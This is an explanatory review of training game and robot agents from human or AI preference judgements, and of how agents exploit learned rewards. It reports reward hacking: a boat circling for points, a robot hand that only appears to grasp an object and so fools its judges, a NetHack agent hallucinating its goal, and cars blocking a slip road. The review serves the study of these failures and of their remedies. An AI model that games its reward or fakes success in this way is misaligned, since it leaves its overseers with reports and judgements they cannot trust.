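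The number of judgements also doesn't show who made them. Fifty answers from each of 15 experienced players may teach a reward model something different from 750 answers by one beginner. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* includes a test with labels from a crowd, and suggests that such labels may mix several conflicting preferences that its methods cannot capture. If half the judges prefer a fast walk and half prefer a careful one, more answers will not resolve the disagreement.

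The recordings may contribute more than the judges. Offline learning algorithms cannot try out actions, so they tend to avoid those that the recordings rarely show. If the recordings contain good play, an agent can do well even with a meaningless reward. OPRIDE made this less likely by using only 5% near-expert recordings and filling the rest with mostly random actions. Even so, its agent scored 57.5 on the pushing task when every reward was zero, and 59.1 with ten comparisons. But on a sweeping task, the comparisons raised the score from 29.0 to 78.5.

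The zero-reward result also casts doubt on part of OPRIDE's table of comparison counts, which gives a score of 1.2 for copying the recordings of the same pushing task. With the learning algorithm used in these experiments, all-zero rewards don't favour any recorded action over another, so the agent should learn to copy the recordings. Luu and colleagues found that training with zero rewards and copying gave nearly the same results on all eight of their datasets. The first ten comparisons may therefore have helped much less on the pushing task than the jump from 1.2 to 50.9 suggests.

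Copying is also a useful baseline for other label counts. On Luu and colleagues' four robot-arm tasks, it succeeded 52% of the time on average. With ten comparisons, the simplest reward model and the three methods without a reward model succeeded between 31% and 42% of the time, so the agents would have done better by copying, with no judge. The Walker agent that scored 90.8 with human judgements may also have done better by copying, which scored 100.4, but results varied enough between runs that this difference could be chance.

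Agents can also fail despite a large number of comparisons if the recordings are poor. Yang and colleagues trained agents to move a point through a simple maze, using 2,000 comparisons for each goal. The agents scored 927 when the goal was in the top left corner but only 6 when it was in the bottom right. The recordings had started in the top left and rarely reached the opposite corner, so a judge had very little play near the bottom right goal to prefer.

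## How are preferences used in large modern games?

A judge can only choose among things the agent does, and in a large three-dimensional game an untrained agent does almost nothing worth choosing. In Bleeding Edge, a 2020 team combat game, an agent pressing random buttons rarely leaves its starting area. Researchers who work with such games therefore usually begin by training a network to imitate recordings of people playing. The resulting agent can walk, climb and use tools, but it copies everything people do, including the mistakes of beginners. The agent then has less to learn from preferences than agents did in Atari, because researchers use them mainly to select which of its existing behaviours someone wants.

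The goal also tends to be a sentence, such as "build a beautiful waterfall", and a person or a program has to judge whether the agent has achieved it. The systems described here are research demonstrations, even when the game is commercial. NERO and Galactic Arms Race, by contrast, used players' preferences in games that the public could play.

### Contests without a score

The BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) contests of 2021 and 2022 asked teams to build agents for four tasks in Minecraft: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen two animals of the same kind beside a village house, and build a new house in the style of the village. The agents were not to harm the village. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view when it ended the attempt counted as its picture.

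The game gives no points for any of this, so people did the scoring. As Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, a judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and said which had done better. TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each player's skill from the results of matches, turned the answers into a rating *x* for each agent on each task. The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale:

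score = (*x* − μ) / max(σ, 1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings on that task. The lower limit of 1 matters when all the agents do about equally badly. If σ is 0.2, an agent whose rating is 0.2 above the mean would score 1 without the limit and could win the contest on a difference nobody would notice. With the limit it scores 0.2. The house task of 2021 was such a case, with scores from −0.12 to 0.18.

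In 2022, the organisers recruited judges on Mechanical Turk, tested their basic knowledge of Minecraft and made them justify every choice in writing. After throwing out 417 poor answers, they had 3,049 left from 65 people. The table gives some of the scores from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
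|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

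The text of the paper gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, but its four task scores add up to 2.91 and average 0.73. No agent scored close to the two human players, who were experts from the research team. The scores cannot show whether agents improved between the two contests, because each contest's ratings only compare the players in that contest.

The judges also answered more detailed questions, which *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) published together with recordings of people doing the tasks. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as the human players, but it chose poor places for them and took poor pictures. A program that only checked for falling water would therefore have rated it far too highly.

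### Why did few teams train on preferences?

The organisers wanted to encourage learning from human feedback, but the most successful teams relied mainly on other methods. None of the top teams in 2021 used live human feedback during training. The winner, KAIROS, trained a network on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise things like caves and animals, used imitation learning for navigation, and programmed much of the rest by hand. GoUp won in 2022 with a similar mixture of methods, including scripts for building the pillars, walls and doors of a house.

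In 2021, the NotYourRL team built a reward model following the method of Ibarz and colleagues, but had no time to collect human comparisons. It instead labelled pairs of clips by rule, ranking human play above the agent's play, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with more than 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of its entry. A network can do well on such labels by learning to tell people from bots, without learning anything about caves or waterfalls. High accuracy on comparisons is therefore of little use if the comparisons don't depend on the task.

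In 2022, KAIROS combined imitation with training on people's comparisons of videos. It won a research prize but scored about the same as the imitation baseline.

Time was probably part of the problem. The 3,049 comparisons took 273 hours, or about 5.4 minutes each, while an Atari comparison took three to five seconds. The contest allowed ten hours of human feedback for retraining an agent on all four tasks, which is enough for 111 comparisons at 5.4 minutes each, or about 28 per task. Comparisons used only for training could be quicker because they don't need written reasons or extra questions, but a judge still has to see whether the animals ended up in the pen. The contests are good evidence that scripts and imitation made better use of ten hours, but only weak evidence about how well comparisons would work with more time.

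### Marking progress in a single recording

Longer recordings are also harder to compare, because two of them may have little in common. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in the Playhouse, a simulated house where a person spends five minutes giving an agent instructions or asking it questions. If one person asks for a row of yellow fruit and another asks what colour something is, there is no sensible way to say which session went better.

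The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, asked people to mark moments within one recording instead. If the instruction was to put a tissue roll in the bath, a rater would click to mark progress when the agent picked up the roll, and an error if it then dropped it. Each mark implies a comparison between two moments: things are better after a positive mark than before it, and worse after a negative one. A network can learn from these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in Atari, but it learns to estimate *U<sub>t</sub>*, how well the session has gone up to step *t*. The agent's reward is the change in this estimate:

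*r<sub>t</sub>* = *U*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *U<sub>t</sub>*

Suppose that *U* rises from 0 to 1 when the agent picks up the roll and falls to 0.1 when the agent drops it. The rewards are then +1 and −0.9, so the agent would gain almost nothing by repeatedly picking up the roll and dropping it. If it instead received a reward of 1 for every pick-up, it would gain 1 each time.

This required far more human work than the Atari experiments. Raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 five-minute recordings, or about 30,000 hours of footage. The program also created errors by giving some recordings the wrong instruction or reply, so that behaviour that had been right no longer matched the words.

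Live conversation was too slow for training, so the program replayed instructions from old sessions in the same rooms and let the agent act. The recorded person could not react to the agent, so the agent could not learn from a real exchange. Agents trained with both imitation and the learned reward still did better than agents that only imitated, including a version with more than twice as many parameters. When people gave new instructions live, the agents trained with both succeeded 89% of the time. Abramson and colleagues report this as 93% of the human success rate in one place and 92% in another, so people must have succeeded about 96% of the time.

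For comparison, other agents learned from exact, programmed rewards on six simple tasks, such as putting one named object next to another. They did well on those tasks but poorly on the varied requests that came from people. For those requests, an imperfect reward that covered whatever people might ask worked better than a perfect reward for a few tasks.

The researchers also repeated the cycle for one instruction, building a tower. They collected 55,000 sessions with the imitation agent and trained a better one, then collected another 66,000 with the new agent and trained again. The agent from the second round outscored people at the task. But Abramson and colleagues warn that raters may favour what looks good at the moment. An agent might then learn not to take down a crooked tower, even when it has to do so before it can build a straight one.

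### Steering an agent that already knows the game

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft Research trained a *Bleeding Edge* agent in the same stages that companies use for chatbots. They began with 9,875 hours of recorded play from 8,788 matches. The agent saw only the screen and controlled all the buttons and joysticks of a gamepad.

They then studied the start of a match, when a player has to run across an island to one of three jump pads, which throw the player onto different parts of the main map. The run takes about ten seconds. The imitation agent reached a pad in 56% of 1,000 attempts, usually the middle one, as people do. After further training on 300 good runs, 100 for each pad, it reached a pad in 89% of attempts and used all three about equally. The researchers wanted it to always use the same pad.

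A program, rather than a person, judged these runs. It ranked runs that reached the chosen pad first, those that reached another pad second, and those that reached none last, with faster runs higher within each group. The program could supply about 500,000 comparisons by comparing every pair of 1,000 runs, but about 100 were enough for the reward model to predict the program's choice more than 90% of the time on new runs. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could have made that many comparisons in less than an hour.

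The reward model learned quickly because it started from the agent's own network, which had already learned to interpret the screen. A version that was given random combinations of the pixels did worse, however many comparisons it was trained on. Imitation therefore gave the agent sensible behaviour and also helped the reward model recognise it.

After 9,600 further attempts, about a day of play, the agent reliably went to the left pad. But when the researchers asked for the right pad, it got there only about 40% of the time. The two tasks look equally hard, and the difference came from the 300 good runs the agent had trained on. After that training, only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad began at the right-hand starting points. Half of all attempts start at those points, and in them the agent almost never did what the reward model would have rewarded.

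To solve this, the researchers added a stage before trial-and-error learning, in which the reward model scored the 1,000 runs and the agent learned to imitate the best 20%. With this stage added, the agent learned to use either pad within the same time. Steering the original imitation agent, without the 300 good runs, also worked more evenly for left and right, but that agent ended up less reliable. Making the agent more competent had reduced the variety in its behaviour, which training on preferences depended on.

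Jelley and colleagues suggest that studios could use such agents as allies, opponents and other characters, or to test games during development. The experiment was much simpler than these uses. It concerned one ten-second choice that a program can check, whereas a designer who wanted a cautious opponent would have to judge the runs personally. Modern games also often have to run at normal speed, so each new behaviour would take about a day of play at the experiment's rate.

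### Asking for feedback before the agent acts

In all the methods so far, the agent has to do something bad before a judge can object. That does little harm in a game, but it could be serious with a robot. ReQueST avoids the problem by having people judge imagined behaviour. Reddy and colleagues introduced it in 2020 with simple two-dimensional tasks. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested it in a small three-dimensional world where an agent eats apples and must not fall off the edge.

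Twenty contractors first explored the world for 160 hours in total, avoiding the edge. A network learned from recordings of this exploration to predict what the screen would show after any series of actions. The program used this rough simulator to generate short videos of what the agent might do. For each video, a contractor drew a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was, from −1 to 1. The first 500 curves covered random behaviour. For the next 200, the program searched for behaviour that the reward model rated very high or very low, so that the contractor could correct the model's mistakes.

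The paper says the curves took ten hours to draw, but its figure of about 90 seconds per curve implies 17.5 hours. A single contractor drew each batch, with instructions to base the curves on the distance to the nearest visible apple. The reward model therefore reflected how one or two people applied the researchers' rule, more than their own preferences.

The agent did no further learning once it was in the real world. It simulated 128 random series of 100 actions, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out the first 50 actions and planned again. It ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for random movement. An ordinary reinforcement learner ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them mistakes by the contractors who explored the world. Removing the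 recordings of these mistakes made no significant difference to the agent's later safety.

The method still needed a hand-written addition. An agent rewarded for being close to an apple has no reason to eat it, because eating it makes it disappear. The researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, a sign that an apple had disappeared. They also tried replacing the curves with simple labels for "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", which would have made the bonus unnecessary. But only about 10 of the first 500 videos showed an apple being eaten, and the agent barely ate one apple per attempt.

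### A language model as the judge

All these methods are limited by human time, so some researchers have handed the judging to an AI model. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) did this for NetHack, a game of exploration and combat in a randomly generated dungeon. The judge was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2.

The language model judged what was happening in the game only from the short messages that NetHack prints on 10% to 20% of its screens, for example when a door opens or a monster dies. The researchers collected these messages from about 10,000 games played by partly trained agents. Llama 2 then compared the messages in pairs and chose the better one or neither. Before choosing, it had to write out background information about NetHack and analyse both messages. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, again with the Bradley-Terry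 formula, so that the large language model did not have to run while the agent was training.

The agent's reward for a message was

*r* / *N*<sup>β</sup>

where *r* is the reward model's output, *N* counts how often the message has appeared in the current game, and β sets how fast the reward shrinks. If β were 1, a door opening for the fourth time would earn a quarter of the original reward. This keeps the agent from opening and closing the same door for ever. Messages with a low *r* earned nothing, which removed some of the noise from the language model's mistakes.

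Agents that trained only on this reward got a higher game score than agents that trained on the score itself. The score-trained agents hurried deeper into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, while the agents with the learned reward fought more, gained experience and lived longer. The learned reward also came earlier than the score, for events that usually lead to something useful, such as a door opening. Human judges helped Enduro agents in the same way by rewarding progress towards overtaking.

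The result is a little less surprising given that Llama 2 was prompted to prefer agents that raised their score by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. Without that instruction, the agents still played well, but not as well.

Changing the sentence in the prompt changed how the agent played. Compared with the prompt that gave no hints, asking for gold raised the gold collected by 106%, and asking for combat raised the number of monsters killed by 150%. Asking for agents that go down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%. The rewards matched the requests quite literally. For the fighting agent, the messages with the highest rewards included both hitting a newt and missing one, so it was rewarded for fighting even when it missed.

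### The agent that hallucinated its goal

One of the hardest tasks in NetHack is to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The game's learning environment gives 50 points for finding the oracle and none for progress towards it. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations, but agents that received both these points and the reward from Llama 2 succeeded about 30% of the time.

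However, they almost never left the first level. The agent waited, often for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mould, then killed and ate it. In NetHack, this causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agent then stood near a monster without attacking and tried to survive until the monster happened to look like the oracle. The environment counted the task as done because it checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the oracle.

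The two rewards seem to have caused this only in combination. Agents with only the 50 points never found the trick, and Llama 2 had not been prompted to reward hallucinating. The agent learned to survive and fight from Llama 2's preferences, and those skills let it reach a flaw in the environment's own check. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour can lead to bad behaviour when added together.

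The wording of the prompt mattered too. With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to agents trained on the ordinary score, so testing only those agents would not have revealed this effect. Agents could also learn the task when the researchers stopped counting hallucinated oracles, though they succeeded less often.

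### Whose preferences does an AI judge express?

Llama 2 had learned about NetHack from text on the internet, and its makers had then adjusted it using people's preferences about chatbot replies rather than about NetHack. Its answers therefore combine what players have written about the game, a general idea of what a helpful reply looks like, and the prompt, which is the only one of the three that someone training an agent controls.

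Klissarov and colleagues checked whether Llama 2's preferences matched people's mainly by looking at the results. Llama 2 favoured messages that a human player would probably favour, and the agents were less likely to kill their pets. This is reasonable evidence that Llama 2's choices reflected some common sense, but it is less direct than giving the same pairs of messages to experienced players and counting how often their choices matched Llama 2's.

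*SIMA 2*, a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, describes a more direct check. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is a version of the Gemini model that plays three-dimensional games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. Most of its training data came from people playing, many of them following another person's spoken or written instructions. It then practised tasks whose success a program could verify, for example by reading text on the screen. Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite, the model on which the agent is based, succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks, and the larger Pro model at 7.0%.

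The researchers used AI judgement to train the agent in ASKA, a Viking survival game that had not been in its training data. One Gemini model can suggest tasks that look achievable from the agent's current position. Gemini then scores a video of the agent's attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything unnecessary on the way. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. On a fixed list of tasks, its scores rose with each round until they passed 50 across the whole list, and on some tasks they exceeded the scores of human players.

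These scores come from the same kind of rating that the agent trained on, so they would also rise if it had learned to get higher ratings from Gemini without doing the tasks better. How well the scores measure the agent's skill depends on how closely the rubric agrees with people. The researchers collected a small set of human judgements about which of two recordings was better, and adjusted the wording of the rubric until Gemini's scores matched them.

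That ties the judge to human preferences, but it can make the agreement look better than it is. Suppose someone tries 20 wordings on 50 pairs, and each wording really agrees with people 80% of the time. If the wordings' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will typically agree with people on about 90% of those pairs by luck. A second set of pairs, kept aside until the wording was final, would give a fairer figure. People also don't always agree with one another. For tasks that no program could check, the researchers collected five human ratings of every video.

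## How do agents exploit errors in a learned reward?

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers or judges did not want. It also happens with hand-written rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) retells the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent trained on the score never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, it scored 20% more than human players on average. The score was exact but rewarded the wrong thing. A learned reward can also fail because it is estimated from a limited number of judgements.

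### Why training finds the mistakes

A reward model learns from clips of what the agent has done so far, so its predictions are most reliable for similar behaviour. As the agent changes its policy to earn more predicted reward, it enters situations that no judge has compared, where some predictions will be wrong. The agent will tend to avoid situations where the predicted reward is too low and return more and more often to those where it is too high.

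In this example, with invented numbers, a judge wants an Enduro agent to overtake other cars:

| Behaviour | True value | Predicted reward | Has the judge seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the car in front | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Overtaking | 8 | 7 | Yes |
| Weaving along the verge | 0 | 12 | No |

The reward model ranks the first two behaviours correctly, so its ranking matches every comparison the judge has made. At first, training works as intended. The agent moves from following to overtaking, and the true value rises from 3 to 8. Then it happens to drive onto the verge and learns to stay there, because the predicted reward rises to 12 even though the true value falls to 0.

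*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the same pattern in language models trained against a fixed reward model. The predicted reward almost always keeps rising, while true performance improves at first and then often declines.

Many small errors can have a similar effect to one large error. Suppose 1,000 behaviours are all worth 5, and the predictions of their worth are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are right on average, but the highest will typically be about 8.2. An agent that picks the behaviour with the highest prediction is therefore choosing mostly on the basis of error, and that error tends to grow with the number of behaviours the agent can try.

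Learned simulators have the same weakness. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained in 2018 inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which worked only because the imitation was imperfect.

### When the judgements stop too early

The endless rallies in Pong came from a test in which Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The resulting reward models captured only part of the true reward, so some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept repeating the same sequence of shots.

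An untrained Pong agent misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed it losing many points and winning very few. A reward model could learn from them that missing the ball is bad without learning that scoring is good. Such a model would rate an endless rally as perfect play. If the judge had compared a clip of such a rally with one in which the agent scored, the judge's choice would have taught the model that scoring is better. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

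### When the judge is wrong

More feedback does not help if the judges cannot see the mistake. In its 2017 account of the project, OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The judges watched through a single camera, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

In this case, the reward model may have predicted the judges' preferences correctly. Showing the judges new clips of the same trick would have produced more answers in its favour. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, but someone first had to notice that the hand was not holding anything.

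If clips in which the hand covers the object win more comparisons, ordinary training will make that position more common. The robot does not need to have any idea that someone is watching, although OpenAI says that such policies "trick the evaluators".

### Combining demonstrations with preferences

Ibarz and colleagues carried out the most detailed early study of reward hacking with learned rewards in Atari games. They mainly wanted to make learning from preferences work in games where an agent rarely does anything useful by chance. They used six of the games from the 2017 study and added Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, which are hard to explore.

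An expert game tester first recorded three to nine playthroughs of each game. The agent learned to imitate these recordings, so the first clips the judge compared showed more purposeful play than random button presses would have. The agent then trained on the learned reward while the judge continued to compare clips. The recordings stayed in its memory throughout, and an extra term in its training objective pushed it to value the expert's actions above the alternatives.

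In some experiments, the program also made comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marking the expert's as better. This added 1,000 comparisons to the judge's 6,800. The table shows the results of this version with a synthetic judge. The last column gives the scores of agents that used the same recordings and learning algorithm but received the game's real score.

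| Game | Expert's average | Recordings and comparisons | Recordings and real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

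The agents beat the expert's average in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, although Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play only for the last two. Adding preferences improved on pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, where they did serious damage unless the program also made its automatic comparisons. (The paper's abstract counts seven games instead of eight.)

Without recordings of expert play, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Even a fifth of them, usually a single game, made a large difference. In Enduro, though, the recordings held the agent back because the expert played rather badly.

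### What human judges rewarded by accident

When human judges replaced the synthetic one, agents did better only in BeamRider and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues attribute part of the difference to what the judges were trying to teach.

In Pong and Breakout, the judge gave more weight to hitting the ball than to scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge marked down clips in which the player died, although the game itself takes away no points for dying, and the agent became passive.

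The judges also preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference trapped agents in repetitive, useless movements rather than helping them in a game that is hard to explore. The same kind of encouragement had worked in 2017 for Enduro, where judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The results may have differed because a car that keeps closing the gap will eventually overtake, while a player can repeatedly set off towards a door without going through it.

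Random mistakes were a smaller problem in most games. Ibarz and colleagues had the synthetic judge give wrong answers at various rates, and found that error rates of 5% to 10%, which were typical of their human judges, did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips are ties. The reward model probably had too few informative answers to outweigh the wrong ones.

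### Training against a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. Although these reward models had already learned from all 6,800 comparisons, the new agents did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. Their predicted reward rose sharply while their game scores collapsed.

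The original agents probably encountered errors in the learned reward too, but the judge saw the resulting behaviour and marked it down. A new agent learns by a different route and may encounter errors that the original agents never did.

Some of these errors seem to have involved timing. The learned rewards followed the real score fairly well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. For example, a reward model might give points for being near a key instead of for picking it up. If an agent always takes the key, its total learned reward will be about the same as its real score. But an agent that walks back and forth beside the key could collect the learned reward indefinitely.

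Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in performance while the reward model was still learning, especially when some answers were wrong. They conclude that continuing feedback is effective against reward hacking in Atari games. But their evidence comes mainly from a synthetic judge that uses the game's score and so always identifies an exploit as worthless. Human judges may miss exploits, as the robot hand shows.

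### Learning the wrong reason

A reward model can also predict a judge's choices for the wrong reasons. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this with simulated robots. A synthetic judge compared whole runs of varying quality, and the reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons per task. The table shows how often the model predicted the judge's choice on new pairs, and how often the robots then succeeded.

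| Task | Correct predictions | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failures came from the learned reward rather than the learning algorithm, because the failing policies scored higher on the learned reward than the successful ones did. On the reaching task, the learned reward was 45 points for the policy trained on it and 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward.

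The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training runs, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the reward model added a small reward for speed. This hardly mattered at ordinary speeds. If each unit of speed adds 0.1, a robot moving at speed 2 gains only 0.2, but one spinning at speed 100 gains 10.

The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon had approached the mouth from in front. Suppose the mouth is at position 0, a point 10 centimetres in front of it is at +10, and a point 10 centimetres behind it is at −10. The reward model should have learned that positions near 0 are best, but "lower is better" fits the training runs almost as well. That rule correctly ranks the mouth above a point in front of it, but it ranks the back of the head above both.

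Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the reward model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the joints' speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot but did not help the feeding robot, whose reward model had misused an input it needed.

More comparisons did not reliably help either. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons for the reaching task from 780 to 52,326, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the average true reward fell from −13 to −43. The success rate rose from 4% to 10%, which is still very poor. When the judge was wrong about 3% of the time, the reward model's accuracy stayed high but the robots' performance dropped sharply. The Atari agents coped with more errors, perhaps because they kept receiving new comparisons.

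The reward model's inputs also need to include whatever the judge cares about. When the reward model had no information about the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A robot that also could not observe the food, but trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time. Designers might therefore unknowingly leave out information that the reward model needs, because the agent can manage without it.

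Asking judges for their reasons can reduce causal confusion. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) links each stated reason to the relevant features of behaviour. If a judge says "because the food reached the mouth", the program can ignore the arm's speed. The resulting reward models showed significantly less causal confusion than those from earlier methods, and could apply the same reasons to new tasks without more comparisons.

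### Do fresh judgements solve the problem?

In the Enduro example, a single comparison between weaving and overtaking would correct the error, but the agent might then find another. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how much repeated correction helps with small language models. In each of four rounds, a much larger model judged new replies to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers retrained the reward model and then the policy. The gap between predicted and true reward shrank with each round. Improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

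The best results came from training on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original state each time. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover once they had exploited the reward model. The 2017 Atari system instead discarded older comparisons and trained a single agent throughout. It is unclear whether the same approach would work for games, where restarting also throws away skills that took millions of steps to learn.

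*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a more discouraging result. The researchers used the exploits that a policy had found, together with examples, to train a new reward model. A policy trained on the new model hacked it too, mostly in different ways. The new model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons, so accuracy again did not reveal the problem. The researchers instead recommend looking for exploits during training and adding a penalty for each one as it appears.

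Tien and colleagues also tried 50 rounds of adding comparisons of the robots' latest runs, and still found reward models that were accurate on test pairs but rewarded the wrong things. The experiment was preliminary, but together with the other two it suggests that fresh judgements are more likely to reduce reward hacking than to eliminate it.

Human preferences may work better when they target the errors directly. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a flawed hand-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. A judge compares the agent's current behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers.

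One task rewards self-driving cars for a high average speed on a motorway. The cars learn to block the slip road so that nobody can join and slow the traffic down. Suppose blocking earns 10 and ordinary driving earns 6, but the judge prefers ordinary driving. To match that preference, the program could raise the reward for ordinary driving above 10 or lower the reward for blocking below 6. The method favours lowering the reward for blocking, because raising the reward for ordinary driving would also encourage the reference drivers' mistakes.

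On four simulated tasks, this method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried, including learning the whole reward from preferences. The judges were again programs that consulted the true reward. When the researchers trained agents on the repaired rewards for longer than usual, performance held up on the traffic and pandemic planning tasks but eventually declined on the insulin dosing task.

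### Can several reward models catch one another's errors?

The 2017 Atari system averaged three reward models, which may disagree about unfamiliar behaviour, but an average can still be too high. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two more cautious rules. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest prediction, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty that grows with the variance of the predictions. The Enduro example might look like this with three models and a penalty of half the variance:

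| Behaviour | Predictions | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 7, 7, 6 | 6.7 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Weaving along the verge | 12, 11, 2 | 8.3 | 2 | −1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average would choose to weave, while either cautious rule would keep it overtaking. Taking the lowest prediction works as long as at least one model does not overestimate the behaviour. If the third model had also predicted 11 for weaving, neither rule would have helped.

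Shared errors of this kind are likely, because the models learn from the same data and often start from the same network. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments in which cautious rules substantially reduced over-optimisation, especially when some judgements were wrong. But it cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement between language reward models was only weakly related to their errors. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, averaging and taking the lowest prediction both worked better, and by the fourth round both came close to the results of pooling all the comparisons.

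### Staying close to known behaviour

Another remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from behaviour that the reward model already knows. Language model developers commonly subtract

β ln(π<sub>new</sub> / π<sub>old</sub>)

from the reward, where π<sub>new</sub> and π<sub>old</sub> are the probabilities of an action under the current policy and the original one. If training has raised an action's probability from 10% to 90%, the logarithm is about 2.2, and with β = 0.5 the agent loses 1.1 points each time it takes that action.

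Penalising departures from the original agent's behaviour can also discourage useful new behaviour. In the Enduro example, weaving has a predicted advantage of 5 over overtaking, so the penalty for weaving would have to be at least 5 points larger than the penalty for overtaking. If the original agent only followed other cars, a penalty strong enough to prevent weaving might also stop the new agent from learning to overtake.

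Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method, which corrects the reward, with a limit of this kind, using the same reference policies. Their method worked better because the reference policies were not good enough to be worth staying close to. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and subtracted its output from the reward, at four strengths. The robots' performance did not improve, apparently because they could exploit the second network's errors as well.

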